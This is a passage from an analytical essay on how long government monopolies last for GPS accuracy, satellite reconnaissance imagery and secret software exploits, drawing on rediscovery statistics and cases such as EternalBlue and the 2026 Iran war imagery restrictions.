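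5. The ship corrects its distances from at least three other satellites in the same way and calculates its position.

The example leaves out errors in the receivers' clocks, which the receivers correct using the fourth satellite. The false satellite positions cause little error, because the station and the ship use the same ones. The station has to keep sending new corrections because the errors keep changing.

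Differential GPS also removes most of the natural errors, such as those caused by atmospheric delays. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Differential Global Positioning System (DGPS)* (1999) gives the error as half a metre close to a station, growing by up to a metre for every 150 kilometres of distance. The specified accuracy for military receivers using the keyed signal alone was 22 metres. A fishing boat with a differential receiver could therefore determine its position more accurately than a warship using only the keyed signal.

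The Coast Guard, then part of the Department of Transportation, ran this service itself. It began research in 1987 because ships entering harbours needed an accuracy of 8 to 20 metres. Marine Link's *USCG DGPS Navigation Service* dates the first continuous public broadcast, from Montauk Point in New York, to 15 August 1990, less than five months after the Defense Department began degrading the signal. The Department of Transportation also planned the Wide Area Augmentation System, which would send corrections by satellite to aircraft across the country. Weeden notes that one part of the government was paying to undo the degradation that another part was imposing. The Defense Department regarded the aviation system as a threat to national security.

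Selective availability probably gave differential GPS more customers, because many people who would have accepted errors of 20 or 30 metres would not accept 100. But harbour pilots and surveyors would have wanted the corrections even without it. According to the government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), the Coast Guard kept its differential stations running after selective availability ended because some users still needed the extra accuracy and a warning when a satellite failed.

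### When the restriction stopped working

The best single date for the effective end is 30 January 1996, when the Coast Guard declared its service operational along the American coasts and major rivers. That was five years and ten months after the military first turned on selective availability. The policy stayed in force for another four years and three months.

Ocean Navigator complained that the correction service was still often unavailable more than a year after that date, and the Coast Guard did not certify it as complete until March 1999. Users also needed a second radio to receive the corrections. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a National Research Council study for Congress, observed that recreational boaters were reluctant to pay for one. Many fishermen kept using Loran-C, an older radio system that could bring them back to within 20 to 30 metres of a known spot. Selective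 availability remained effective against hikers and drivers with ordinary receivers until it ended.

Selective availability was aimed at hostile states, but they could have got around it more easily than a hiker could, by broadcasting their own corrections to the GPS signal. The transmitters were small and needed no more than about 120 watts, and a few of them could cover a large region. An army could have made them awkward to bomb by putting them next to a hospital and using them for civilian shipping as well. By early 1996, Russia's GLONASS system also offered an alternative that needed no corrections.

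### Why the government ended it

Under a presidential policy announced in March 1996, the government intended to end selective availability "within a decade" while giving the armed forces time to prepare. The policy followed nearly a year of argument between civilian and military agencies. From 2000, the Defense Department had to reassess the policy every year and report to the president.

Officials ended selective availability at its first reassessment. In secret memos that the Clinton Presidential Library later released, Defense Secretary William Cohen judged that it had "minimal military utility" and that the economic and diplomatic benefits of a better signal far outweighed this. White House staff noted that enemy weapons guided by GPS had not appeared as expected and that the military had demonstrated a way to block the signal in a chosen region. By then, GPS had more than 4 million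 users worldwide.

The degraded signal was accurate enough for many hostile purposes, which supports Cohen's judgement. For a hypothetical short-range missile that lands within 600 metres of its target half the time, guidance from the degraded signal would have cut that distance to about 215 metres, and the full civilian signal would have cut it to about 160. A nuclear or biological warhead would not need even that accuracy. Selective availability could have protected a small, hardened target against a cruise missile with ordinary explosives, but an attacker able to build such a missile could probably have used differential GPS too.

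The timing surprised the industry, which had expected selective availability to end in 2003 or 2004. Some people suspected that the administration wanted to undercut Galileo, the European Union's proposed satellite navigation system, and others that it wanted to help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign. The suspicion about Galileo was at least partly correct. Samuel Berger and Neal Lane, Clinton's advisers on national security and science, told him that acting now might influence the Europeans, and added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." The head of NASA flew to a conference in Edinburgh to announce the news. A man in Oregon celebrated by burying a "GPS stash" and posting its coordinates online, which started the hobby of geocaching, according to Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability*.

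The satellites stopped adding the error at about 04:05 Universal Time on 2 May 2000. Clinton had ordered the Defense Department to keep the ability to turn it back on, so manufacturers still had to design for an error they could no longer observe. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without that ability.

### Rival systems

The Soviet Union began launching GLONASS navigation satellites in 1982, less than five years after the first GPS launch. Russia completed the set of 24 in early 1996. The engineer Gerald Cook, who monitored GLONASS from southern California between 1995 and 1997, found it about as accurate as GPS without selective availability. But several satellites failed, and Russia did not launch replacements during that time. By 2000 GLONASS was barely usable, and Russia later had to rebuild it.

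| System | Operator | Start of service | Time after GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | United States | December 1993 | – |
| GLONASS | Russia | Early 1996, followed by years of decline | About 2 years |
| Galileo | European Union | December 2016 | 23 years |
| BeiDou | China | 2020 worldwide | Over 26 years |

Rivals therefore matched GPS either two years or more than twenty years later, depending on whether a system has to keep working to count as a match. Europe and China started late, partly because they could use GPS for free, so the longer figure overstates how long they needed to master the technology. In the 1980s and 1990s the United States also blocked European proposals to share in running GPS or build an international system. Weeden argues that American pressure to drop Galileo only strengthened European support for it. According to the aviation journalist Lopez, a 1995 study ordered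 by Congress warned that selective availability made foreigners doubt they could rely on GPS. The restriction probably encouraged competitors, though Europe also wanted independence and work for its own space industry.

### From global to regional denial

Selective availability made GPS less accurate for every civilian user worldwide, and the military could not limit it to a war zone. The military replaced it with jamming, which transmits radio noise to drown out the weak satellite signals. Jamming blocks GPS entirely, but only within range of the transmitter.

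American forces have to keep using GPS in areas where they are jamming the civilian signals. The military signals were already encrypted, and Clinton's order kept the encryption on. The military then developed M-code, a new encrypted signal designed to keep working while American forces jammed the civilian ones.

Galileo threatened this plan because the European Union intended to place Galileo's encrypted signal on top of M-code, so the United States could not jam one without jamming the other. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, asked European defence ministers to intervene. Several agreed with him but had no say in the programme. The European Union did not agree to move its signal until 2004, in a wider deal that also made the civilian signals of the two systems work together. Once a rival had its own satellite programme, the United States needed that rival's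 cooperation to keep regional denial practical.

The United States no longer has an exclusive ability to jam satellite navigation effectively, although many American officials had assumed it would. Truck drivers have used jammers to hide from their employers, and in 2024 an association of flight operators found that false GPS signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly near war zones. The 2004 agreement made jamming a worse problem in one respect. Receivers can now combine several countries' civilian signals, but those signals use similar frequencies, so one jammer can block them all.

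Only the American military and the users it authorises can use the encrypted signals. The military formally began encrypting its precise signal in January 1994, so this period of exclusive use has lasted almost 33 years and has not ended. However, civilian receivers have roughly matched military ones for accuracy since 2000, and the main remaining advantage of the encrypted signals is that they are much harder to jam or fake.

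## Satellite imagery, from Corona to commercial satellites

Photographic reconnaissance and GPS are the two American military space systems that the public eventually came to share. Photographic reconnaissance from space began in August 1960, and the Soviet Union caught up in less than two years. Ordinary buyers had to wait until 1999 for pictures as sharp as those American analysts used in the 1960s.

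### What a satellite can see

A digital satellite image is made up of squares, each with a single shade or colour. Its ground resolution is the width of ground that one square covers. *Secrets for sale* (Dehqanzada and Florini, 2000), a Carnegie Endowment study of the first detailed commercial imagery, notes that going from 10 metres to 1 metre gives 100 times as many squares for the same area, because the squares shrink in both directions. The table shows how many squares a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide would fill.

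| Resolution | Squares the tank fills | What an analyst can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.4 percent of one | Lakes, large fields, the outline of a city |
| 10 m | A quarter of one | Runways, main roads, large ships and buildings |
| 1 m | About 25 | Cars, and whether a large vehicle is a truck or a tank |
| 0.3 m | About 270 | Types of car and aircraft, road markings |

Early satellites used film, which has no pixels, so their resolution figures are estimates of the smallest thing an analyst could make out. A picture's military value depends not only on its sharpness but also on how soon it arrives and how often the satellite comes back, because aircraft photographed at an airfield may be gone an hour later.

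### Corona and Zenit

Corona, a joint CIA and US Air Force project, photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film back to Earth in a capsule. An aircraft caught the capsule by its parachute over the Pacific. After eighteen months of failures, the first film came back in August 1960. It showed objects as small as about 12 metres across and, according to the CIA, covered more Soviet territory than all U-2 spy plane flights combined.

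The Soviet equivalent, Zenit, was closely related to the spacecraft that carried Yuri Gagarin. According to the spaceflight database Orbital Focus, the first Zenit to reach orbit, in April 1962, came down a day early because of a fault in its orientation system. The rocket carrying the next one exploded 300 metres above the launch pad. The first fully successful mission began on 28 July 1962, about 23 months behind the Americans. Both countries had started designing reconnaissance satellites in the 1950s and had the rockets to launch them, so the American lead was unlikely to last long.

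Some later lags were longer. In December 1976 the United States launched a reconnaissance satellite with a digital camera, which could deliver pictures in minutes instead of days. The Soviet Union took six years to launch one of its own. China recovered its first reconnaissance film in 1975, fifteen years after Corona.

### Why the public waited so long

| Date | Satellite or seller | Resolution | Who could have the pictures |
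|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Corona, United States | About 12 m | American government |
| July 1963 | Gambit, United States | About 1 m at best | American government |
| July 1972 | Landsat 1, United States | 80 m | Anyone |
| July 1982 | Landsat 4, United States | 30 m | Anyone |
| February 1986 | SPOT 1, France | 10 m | Anyone |
| 1987 | Soviet film archive | 5 m | Foreign buyers |
| 1992 | Russian film archive | 2 m | Foreign buyers |
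| September 1999 | Ikonos, United States | 1 m | Anyone, under an American licence |
| August 2014 | WorldView-3, United States | 0.3 m | Anyone, under an American licence |

At a resolution of about 10 metres, public access to satellite images lagged government access by 25 years, from Corona to SPOT. Counting from Gambit, the lag was about 29 years at 2 metres and 36 years at 1 metre. The 1-metre lag falls to 33 years if we count from 1966, when an improved Gambit began taking such images more reliably. Frequent coverage took longer to become public. According to Ifri (2026), a French foreign policy institute, only states had images of about a metre with frequent repeat visits until the early 2010s.

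Government satellites also stayed ahead of commercial ones in sharpness. In August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad, and outside analysts put its resolution at about 10 centimetres, three times sharper than the best commercial photographs. Exclusive use of the sharpest cameras is therefore a censored case, meaning that its end has not yet been observed, even though anyone can now buy images as sharp as those that were exclusive in 1963.

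Secrecy was one reason for the delay. The government did not admit to having the satellites until 1978, and it could hardly sell their pictures before then. The agency that ran them, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), stayed secret until 1992. According to NRO (2024), most members of Congress did not know it existed, and anyone who spoke its name outside a secure building risked prosecution. President Clinton did not order the release of the Corona pictures until February 1995 (CIA, *CORONA*, 1995), almost 23 years after the last capsule came down. The secrecy hid little from the Soviet Union, which could track the satellites and had its own.

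Cost was another obstacle. A film satellite was useless once its film ran out, so the operator had to keep launching new ones. Digital cameras removed that problem, but launches remained risky. Of the first five American commercial satellites built for detailed pictures, only Ikonos worked. One failed in orbit in 1997, and launch failures destroyed the other three between April 1999 and September 2001.

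Satellite imagery also had few buyers. Landsat's customers were mostly governments, oil and mining companies, and universities. In 1985 the American government handed the running of Landsat to a private company, EOSAT, which raised the price of some scenes to $4,400, and many researchers stopped buying. The company still needed public money to keep going.

Until 1988, American rules barred civil satellites from taking pictures sharper than 10 metres. A 1984 law allowed private operators to apply for licences but made them offer their pictures to every buyer on the same terms, which put off investors who wanted to sell exclusive coverage.

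By the early 1990s, permission was probably the tightest of these constraints. Lockheed, an American aerospace company, applied in 1993 to operate a satellite with 1-metre resolution before the government had decided whether to allow one, so it evidently thought it could find the money and the customers. The rules mattered less in the 1960s and 1970s, because hardly any private firm could have afforded a satellite or processed its images with the computers of the time.

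### How the state monopoly ended

France had no reconnaissance satellite until 1995, so it had less to protect than the two superpowers. It paid for SPOT largely with public money and set up a company to sell the images. Within months of the first satellite's launch, newspapers and television stations were using its images of the burning reactor at Chernobyl. Dehqanzada and Florini note that some misread them and reported the wrong number of reactors on fire.

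The Soviet Union began selling old film from its satellites in 1987 to earn foreign currency, and in 1992 Russia offered pictures with a resolution of 2 metres. Orders were slow and the newest pictures were rarely on sale. But American officials could no longer argue that keeping American companies out of the market would prevent the sale of detailed pictures.

Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in October 1992. It dropped the requirement to treat all buyers alike and made it easier for companies to get licences. In March 1994 a directive from President Clinton allowed companies to sell 1-metre pictures abroad, but let the government interrupt the service in a crisis. Lockheed got its licence the following month. The company took more than five years to get a satellite working, partly because the first Ikonos never reached orbit.

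The immediate effect on security seems to have been small. John Copple, who ran Space Imaging, which operated Ikonos, told the industry newsletter Satellite Today (2000) that after seven months "not much has happened from a national security standpoint". But his company sold the images, the newsletter quoted him with some scepticism, and seven months was too short to learn much.

### Limits on detail

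The government still controlled how much detail American companies could sell. By 2001 it was licensing half-metre satellites, but it barred the sale of anything sharper to ordinary customers. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could resolve 0.41 metres, and its operator had to degrade the images to 0.5 metres before selling them to those customers. In June 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to lower the limit to 0.25 metres, after the American operator had argued that it needed a head start. Foreign companies were then selling nothing much sharper than half a metre, so the government relaxed the restriction before foreign competition had made it ineffective.

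American companies faced a stricter limit on images of Israel. A 1996 law, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, barred them from selling images more detailed than those available from foreign commercial sources. Officials set the limit at 2 metres and also applied it to the Palestinian territories. From about 2012, the European company Airbus sold half-metre images of the same places. Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, archaeologists who used satellite images to monitor ancient sites, pointed this out in 2018, but the US government kept the limit at 2 metres until summer 2020, when it changed it to 0.4 metres.

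The Israel limit thus lasted about eight years after equivalent foreign pictures became available, even though Congress had tied it to the foreign market. Before the limit could be relaxed, an official had to find that foreign pictures were "readily and consistently available", and there was no deadline for that finding.

In 2020 the Commerce Department applied the same comparison to all licensed satellites, with a deadline. Companies had complained that its first draft was too restrictive and gave them a reason to leave the United States, according to the Commerce Department's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). Under the final rule, as Breaking Defense (2020) put it, American operators gained a right to sell any imagery that customers could buy in a foreign country. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, sorts satellites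 into three tiers:

- Tier 1 satellites produce data that customers can already get from suppliers without an American licence. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) explains that it compares unenhanced data, meaning what the satellite itself collects before further processing.
- Tier 2 satellites have equivalents only among other American-licensed systems.
- Tier 3 satellites have no equivalent anywhere. NOAA can place temporary conditions on them, normally for no more than three years.

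Radar satellites, which can take images at night and through cloud, were the main test of the time limit. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the Defense Department had insisted on capping the resolution of radar images sold to buyers outside the American government, because it feared the images would reveal secrets about military bases. The department could extend a condition past three years only if the secretary of defense or state personally requested and justified it.

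The first three years ended on 19 July 2023. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* announced the removal of 39 conditions, including all those on the radar band that most of these satellites use. The secretary of defense kept a few others, which he has to renew every year. Umbra, an American radar company, promptly released an image with a resolution of 16 centimetres, according to SpaceRef. The conditions ended on schedule because keeping them required a senior official to act, whereas the Israel limit, which had no expiry date, stayed too long.

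### Buying the pictures instead of banning them

American licences let the government order a company to withhold pictures for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that the government has never formally used it.

In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon paid Space Imaging about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the country, rather than ordering the company to withhold them. The arrangement lasted about two months. Journalists called it "checkbook shutter control", but it spared the government a court case over censorship.

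The purchase worked because Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in such detail. A second American satellite, QuickBird, reached orbit that same month, but its pictures were not yet on sale. Similarly, after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the French company that sold SPOT images stopped supplying Iraq. The American-led coalition later moved two army corps west across the desert, apparently without Iraq noticing. Iraq had also lost the use of its reconnaissance aircraft, so the lack of SPOT images does not fully explain this.

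Dehqanzada and Florini wrote in 2000 that attempts to control access were "bound to fail" because too many countries with different interests would soon have satellites. They reported that at least eleven companies from five countries expected to have detailed imaging satellites in orbit by 2003, but only a handful succeeded. Their argument was sound, but with so few satellites in orbit, a determined government could still keep images of a war zone off the market.

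### Suspending Ukraine's access, March 2025

In March 2025 President Trump paused intelligence and military aid to Ukraine. The pause extended to an online service that the American government used to share unclassified satellite pictures it had bought. Maxar, the American satellite company that ran the service and is now called Vantor, confirmed the suspension on 7 March. Коваленко (2025) reported in *Maxar відновила доступ до супутникових знімків для України* that the service was working again for Ukrainian users by 12 March.

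Ukraine lost a free supply of good satellite pictures for about a week. It could still buy pictures from European companies and use a Finnish radar satellite that a Ukrainian charity had paid for in 2022. The interruption may have had a longer effect on other customers. According to CJR, American companies saw more interest afterwards from governments that wanted satellites under their own control.

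### The Iran war, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the world's land every day, and news organisations relied on it to check official accounts of the fighting. It withdrew access in three steps:

1. On 6 March, Planet put a four-day delay on new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones.
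2. On 11 March it extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran.
3. On 4 April it stopped supplying the pictures indefinitely, back to about 9 March, and offered to release some case by case.

Planet said the delays in March were its own decision. For the third step, it told customers that the government had asked all satellite companies to withhold pictures voluntarily. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported that Vantor denied receiving any request but was already limiting who could buy pictures of places where American and allied forces were operating. The American government is these companies' biggest customer, according to *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (Militarnyi, 2026), which makes compliance with its requests less than fully voluntary.

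Planet reopened its withheld archive in early July, after almost four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But some pictures remained restricted. In October the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in a notice, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that the areas where it could not deliver had shrunk considerably in recent weeks. Those areas had included parts of Europe and North America. In late November Militarnyi still described Planet's access to the region as only partly restored.

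Foreign suppliers undermined the restrictions almost immediately. According to Asia Times, MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, kept posting pictures throughout the campaign of American forces, including tanker aircraft at Gulf bases, and of damage from Iranian strikes. Planet told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had checked the images MizarVision posted during the war and that none came from Planet's satellites. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the American government's space commerce office, said that when American companies stopped selling pictures of certain places, competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered their own.

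Iran may not have needed American pictures. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used them, and cited a *Financial Times* report that Iran had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024. The Space Review reports that China also bought commercial pictures and passed them to Iran. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies over the supply or publication of such images.

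Journalists lost more than Iran did, though they also found substitutes. Airbus sold detailed pictures for a few hundred dollars each, and the European Union's Copernicus satellites provided free ones at about 10 metres. The *Washington Post* used pictures that Iran had published, after checking them against Copernicus and older Planet images. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at fifteen American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. None of these sources could replace daily pictures of the same place, which investigators had used to find unreported events and to follow ships that hid their position.

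The best argument for withholding images is that it denies an enemy the newest ones, which show where aircraft and ships are now. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite hold adds anything. It might add a little, because a two-week-old image can still show whether a missile hit a building or where a new radar is. But that benefit also depends on the enemy having no other supplier. Some critics suspect that the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, since early images had helped show that an American strike had probably hit a school. The government has not explained its reasons.

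Congress may make such restrictions easier to impose. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would enforce limits on what imaging companies with government contracts can release to the public, though it would not stop MizarVision. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* concludes that the bill would effectively end the contracted companies' freedom to decide for themselves.

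## Software exploits kept secret by governments

The American government could keep satellite pictures off the market because only a few companies had satellites, but it can't control who finds flaws in ordinary software, because anyone with a copy of a program can search it. A government that finds a flaw has exclusive use of it only until an outsider finds it too, as outsiders did with GCHQ's discoveries in cryptography. Researchers have studied hundreds of these secret flaws, enough to produce statistics on how long they stay secret.

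A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities, for example to run the attacker's own commands. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has not released a fix, known as a patch. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the problem.

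Spies can often get into a computer through an old flaw, because many owners don't install patches. They may need a zero-day against a careful target. Governments also use zero-days to test their own defences. But keeping a zero-day secret leaves everyone who runs the same software exposed, including the government's own citizens.

In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) says the government first disclosed this process after allegations that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. The decision depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Secrecy mostly harms the public if rivals usually have the flaw already, but if they rarely do, disclosure gives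 up a useful tool and leaves rivals with theirs.

### How long 207 exploits lasted

The best data on secret exploits come from a private group that developed them between 2002 and 2016. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined 207 of the exploits, after the group had removed another 20 to 30 because they were too sensitive.

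| What had happened by March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that its maker still updated | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that its maker no longer updated | 13 |
| An outsider found the flaw, and a security notice or patch followed | 69 |
| An outsider mentioned the flaw publicly, but no security notice followed | 6 |
| The group disclosed the flaw itself | 8 |
| The maker removed the flaw while revising the program, apparently without noticing it | 21 |
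| Uncertain | 24 |

To measure lifespans, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or made public by an outsider. They treated the secret ones as censored cases because their full lifespans were unknown. By their estimate, a quarter of the exploits became public within 1.5 years, half within 5.1 years and three quarters within 9.5 years. Because so many were still secret, they calculated the average by assuming a constant risk of discovery and extending the survival curve until almost none remained secret. This gave an average of 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

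These figures start at the discovery of the flaw. The group typically needed another 22 days to build a working exploit, so exclusive use was about three weeks shorter than the full period.

Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw that lasted significantly longer than the others, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Seven of the nine exploits that the group had bought from outsiders became public, after less than a year and a half on average, and software revisions removed the flaws behind the other two. A flaw offered for sale may well be known to people other than the seller and the buyer.

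Exploit developers told the researchers that they lost most of their exploits when the software changed, and fewer when someone else found the flaw. A routine update can make an exploit useless on new versions even if the flaw is still secret.

Ablon and Bogart also calculated how much of a stockpile would become public over a given period if its owner regularly threw out the flaws that were already public. The median was 5.76 percent for a year and 0.87 percent for 90 days. Over the whole 14 years it was 40 percent, including the eight flaws that the group disclosed itself. A rediscovery rate can therefore look negligible or alarming if it is quoted without the period it covers.

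### A higher estimate from public bug reports

In *Taking Stock*, the Harvard researchers Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated from public bug reports that 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities were rediscovered within a year. They also suggested that vulnerabilities the American government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

Problems with both claims soon emerged. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the apparent rediscoveries in the Chrome browser, and that others were repeat reports from the same person. They also withdrew the claim about government secrets, calling it at best a thought experiment.

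Herr and colleagues published a corrected version in October. They checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted a rediscovery only when two different parties reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate fell to 12.7 percent, or 340 of 2,679 serious vulnerabilities.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8 percent |
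| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0 percent |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9 percent |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5 percent |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Heartbleed went unnoticed for years before Google and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently within days of each other. But OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

### From a yearly rate to a half-life

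If a secret has a constant chance *r* of rediscovery each year, the share of secrets that survive *t* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting this equal to one half gives the half-life, the time by which half of them are gone:

*t* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 20 percent a year, for example, half the secrets are gone after ln 2 / (−ln 0.8) ≈ 0.693 / 0.223 ≈ 3.1 years.

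Under the same assumption, the chance that a government with ten independent secrets still has all of them a year later is (1 − *r*)<sup>10</sup>.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Estimate | Half gone after | Chance that all ten last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 percent | Ablon and Bogart | 11.8 years | 56 percent |
| 12.7 percent | Herr and colleagues, October | 5.1 years | 26 percent |
| 15 percent | Herr and colleagues, July, low end | 4.3 years | 20 percent |
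| 20 percent | Herr and colleagues, July, high end | 3.1 years | 11 percent |

Even at the lowest rate, a government with ten secrets has a 44 percent chance of losing at least one within a year. Real secrets are not fully independent, because researchers who hear of one flaw tend to look for more in the same part of the program. This makes a government more likely to lose several related secrets together.

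The first row conflicts with RAND's own survival data. If 5.7 percent of the exploits had been lost each year, half would have remained after almost twelve years. Instead, half were gone after 5.1 years, which implies a loss of about 12.8 percent a year, nearly the same as Harvard's corrected rate.

The two estimates probably differ mainly because they were calculated differently. The 5.7 percent figure is the median of rates that varied widely from year to year, and its calculation included exploits whose fate was uncertain and exploits that software revisions had disabled. The survival analysis left both groups out, which probably made the measured lifespans somewhat too short. For predicting how long an exploit will stay secret, though, the survival curve is still the better guide, and the 5.7 percent rate is too optimistic.

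### Why the two studies measured different things

The close match between 12.7 and 12.8 percent is partly luck. The RAND sample consists of working exploits that professionals kept, about 60 percent of them for closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. The Harvard sample covers flaws in open-source software that people reported to the maker to be fixed, many of which might be useless to a spy. An exploit can also depend on several flaws and stop working when the software maker fixes any one of them. If each of three flaws independently has a 12.7 percent chance of being rediscovered within a year, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one will be.

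The Harvard figures are also not true yearly rates, because the count starts when someone reports a flaw and in practice stops when the maker releases a patch, after which there is little reason to report it again. In Chrome, 6.9 percent of flaws had a second report within a month and 10.2 percent within a year. If the first month's rate had continued, the figure for the year would have been about 58 percent. The slowdown may mean that several people find the easy flaws quickly while nobody else finds the harder ones, or it may reflect the patches. Flaws that a government keeps secret stay unpatched, so the Harvard rate could be too low for them.

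Critics of the RAND study also thought its rate was too low. Flashpoint, a security company, objected that outsiders could not check the data. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, head of the zero-day seller Exodus Intelligence, put the average life closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. If the risk of loss is constant, an average life of one year means losing 63 percent of a stockpile every year. Brown knew the market well, but his estimate was a personal impression rather than a count.

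Neither study measured how often a rival finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what governments most want to know. Clary points out that the true rate could be lower than RAND's, because American and foreign agencies may search different software. It could also be higher, because they may use similar methods. Ablon and Bogart themselves describe the assumption that public researchers resemble a rival agency as weak. Some of the exploits they counted as secret may have had a second owner for years. Their results, like the cryptographic discoveries, are therefore evidence only of how long public discovery took.

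### EternalBlue

Both studies also left out theft, which ended the NSA's exclusive use of EternalBlue, its best-known exploit. EternalBlue gave the agency access to computers running Microsoft Windows. Former officials told reporters in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 or earlier | The NSA begins using EternalBlue, according to former officials |
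| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers starts publishing stolen NSA tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch, reportedly after a warning from the NSA |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, a program that uses EternalBlue to spread, locks computers and demands a ransom |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, a destructive program that also uses EternalBlue, spreads from Ukraine |

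WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, which the White House estimated had caused about $10 billion in damage.

The NSA therefore kept EternalBlue from the public for at least five years, about the median lifespan in the RAND study. It is less certain when exclusive use ended, because the date of the theft is not public and the thieves may have shared the exploit before they published it. A rival can also learn from a tool in use, as Germany did from the captured magnetron. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an attack the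 group had observed.

Microsoft released the patch 59 days before WannaCry, but many owners had not installed it. Critics of the NSA argued that it should have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, which would have given people more time to update. But an earlier patch would not have protected everyone. Ablon and Bogart mention that Conficker, an older malicious program, still infected nearly a million machines six years after the flaw it used was patched.

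Calculations that treat secrets as independent are misleading because one theft can expose many at once. At a 5.7 percent yearly rate, the chance that outsiders would independently find all of a given ten secrets in the same year is roughly one in three trillion, but a single thief can take all ten together. The Shadow Brokers published many tools at once, and in March 2017 WikiLeaks separately revealed part of the CIA's stock. Herr and colleagues noted that outsiders had already found only one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release. They warned against treating that as a 20 percent rediscovery rate, since nobody outside the NSA knew what share of its stock had leaked.

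### What AI changes

AI increases the amount of searching for flaws. If it made each secret flaw ten times as likely to be found at any given moment, a half-life of 5.1 years would fall to about six months, and one of 11.8 years to about fourteen months.

A tenfold increase in searching is realistic. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, it and about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. By comparison, the Harvard study's Firefox sample contained 472 vulnerabilities over five years, although it included only serious ones.

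But finding ten times as many flaws does not necessarily make the rediscovery of a particular secret ten times as likely, partly because that depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws at random. If the software contains 20,000, they will find half of a government's secrets, but if it contains a million, only 1 percent. Security experts disagreed about how many flaws there are long before AI could search for them. According to Ablon and Bogart, Bruce Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, whereas Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the American government to buy up the market.

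How long exploits stay secret also depends on which flaws AI finds. Older automatic tools fed programs random data to make them crash, and often found different flaws than skilled people did by reading the code. This may be one reason the secret exploits in the RAND study lasted so long. AI models can also read code, so they may find the kinds of flaws that earlier tools missed. If many defenders use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws.

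Anthropic's report does not give the share of its discoveries that someone else had already made, so it provides no new rediscovery rate. One case from 2025 shows that such overlap happens. Google announced that its AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that was previously known only to attackers. This was not a fully independent rediscovery, because Google's investigators knew where to search after seeing signs of a coming attack.

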